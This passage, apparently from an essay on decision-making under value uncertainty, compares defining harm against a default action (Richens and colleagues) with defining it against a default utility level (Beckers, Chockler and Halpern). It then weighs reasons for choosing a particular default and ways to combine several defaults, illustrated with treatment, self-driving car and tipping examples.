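In an example from Richens and colleagues, half of untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would otherwise have lived, amounting to 10% of all patients. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

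The comparison changes if one of the treatments is already standard practice. Assuming that the two treatments' effects are independent of each other and of what would happen without treatment, the harm is:

| Action | Harm compared with no treatment | Compared with treatment 1 | Compared with treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

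An agent that gives any extra weight to harm chooses treatment 1 if the default is no treatment or treatment 1, and treatment 2 if the default is treatment 2. The default action always has zero harm. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when measuring a medicine's harm, and standard clinical practice when judging negligence. Both defaults are sensible, but each suits a different question about a doctor's responsibility.

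Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action, because the default action itself could then never count as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, even if following the guidelines was the default. They use a default level of utility instead. In their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default level and worse than an alternative outcome.

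Their examples show how much this level depends on expectations. Deciding not to give a friend golf clubs doesn't normally harm the friend. But if the friend is a caddy who has received new clubs at the start of every season, the default may include the clubs, in which case withholding them is a harm. Failing to tip a waiter may also be a harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

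In another example, Bob's self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, and Bob, who is in the driver's seat, suffers a minor injury. His utility is 0.5, compared with 1 if he were uninjured and 0 if the cars had collided. If the default is 1, the car has harmed Bob, though the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified because doing nothing would have been worse. If the default is 0.5 or lower, the car hasn't harmed him.

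Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default level, and they consider this flexibility an advantage. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can then see that they disagree about the default. This is a fair defence of a definition meant to clarify disputes, but an agent that has to act needs a specific default level. Choosing one is harder with several value hypotheses, because each hypothesis needs its own level. Choosing a default action is easier in this respect, because the action's value under each hypothesis serves as the default level.

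### Reasons to favour a particular default

None of this shows that using a default is a mistake. It shows that a default needs reasons, and there are several good ones.

People often know more about the status quo than about the alternatives. A hospital has years of data on its current treatment and may have none on a new one. But as Bostrom and Ord point out, a change with uncertain effects could also turn out better than expected. The uncertainty is a reason to keep the default only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. An agent can also know what happens under the default without knowing how good that outcome is.

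A default may have consent or authority behind it. If people have voted for a law, or a patient has agreed to a treatment, an agent may have no right to replace it merely because another option ranks higher under the agent's own hypotheses about values. This reason for keeping a default doesn't depend on the default being good. It is strongest when the people affected had a real choice, and weak when someone imposed the arrangement on them or nobody chose it.

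Leaving the default may be irreversible, because a lost forest or culture may be impossible to restore, whereas an agent that stays can usually leave later. Even a reversible change can have high transition costs, and Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States switching to metric units. But staying can also be irreversible. If a species is dying out under current policy, doing nothing permanently removes the option of saving it.

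An explicit default is also easier to debate than a hidden one. In the lava example, the zero came from an engineer's encoding of the terrain, which few people would think to question. "We will not make anyone worse off than under the current law" is a judgment that people can understand and reject. In the running example, it is much easier to discuss whether Stay is a suitable default than whether the values under hypothesis 2 should be 40 lower.

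These reasons can favour different defaults. The best-understood policy may lack legitimate authority, and the policy people voted for may cause irreversible damage. Choosing among these defaults also requires a judgment about what matters.

### Using several defaults

An agent could avoid relying on one default by requiring an option to be at least as good as each of several defaults under every hypothesis. This is the same as comparing the option with a single imaginary default whose value under each hypothesis is the highest among those defaults.

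In the running example, with Stay and C as defaults, the imaginary default is worth 12 and 56, and only C passes. With Stay and A, it is worth 30 and 50, and no option passes. Some option is no longer guaranteed to be acceptable, because the agent can't choose the imaginary default. If the agent then returns to one of the real defaults, it has to decide which one.

The agent could instead choose the option whose smallest gain over the imaginary default is largest, even if that gain is negative. With Stay and A as defaults, this selects A, with a smallest gain of −5. If every available option is a default, the imaginary default has the highest available value under each hypothesis, and the rule becomes minimax regret. Adding defaults therefore moves the zero towards the highest value available under each hypothesis, but the agent still has to decide which defaults to include. Including a disastrous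 default does no harm here. If the car's defaults are a crash and careful driving, the imaginary default is careful driving.

A less demanding way to use several defaults is to apply maximin over gains with each one separately and see whether the choice changes. If it doesn't, the agent can act without deciding which default is right. In the running example, the agent chooses B whether the default is Stay, B, or any other option whose value is between 31 and 41 higher under hypothesis 2 than under hypothesis 1. People who disagree about whether to use Stay or B as the default can therefore still agree on what to do. If some of them favour A or C as the default, they have to argue about which default to use.
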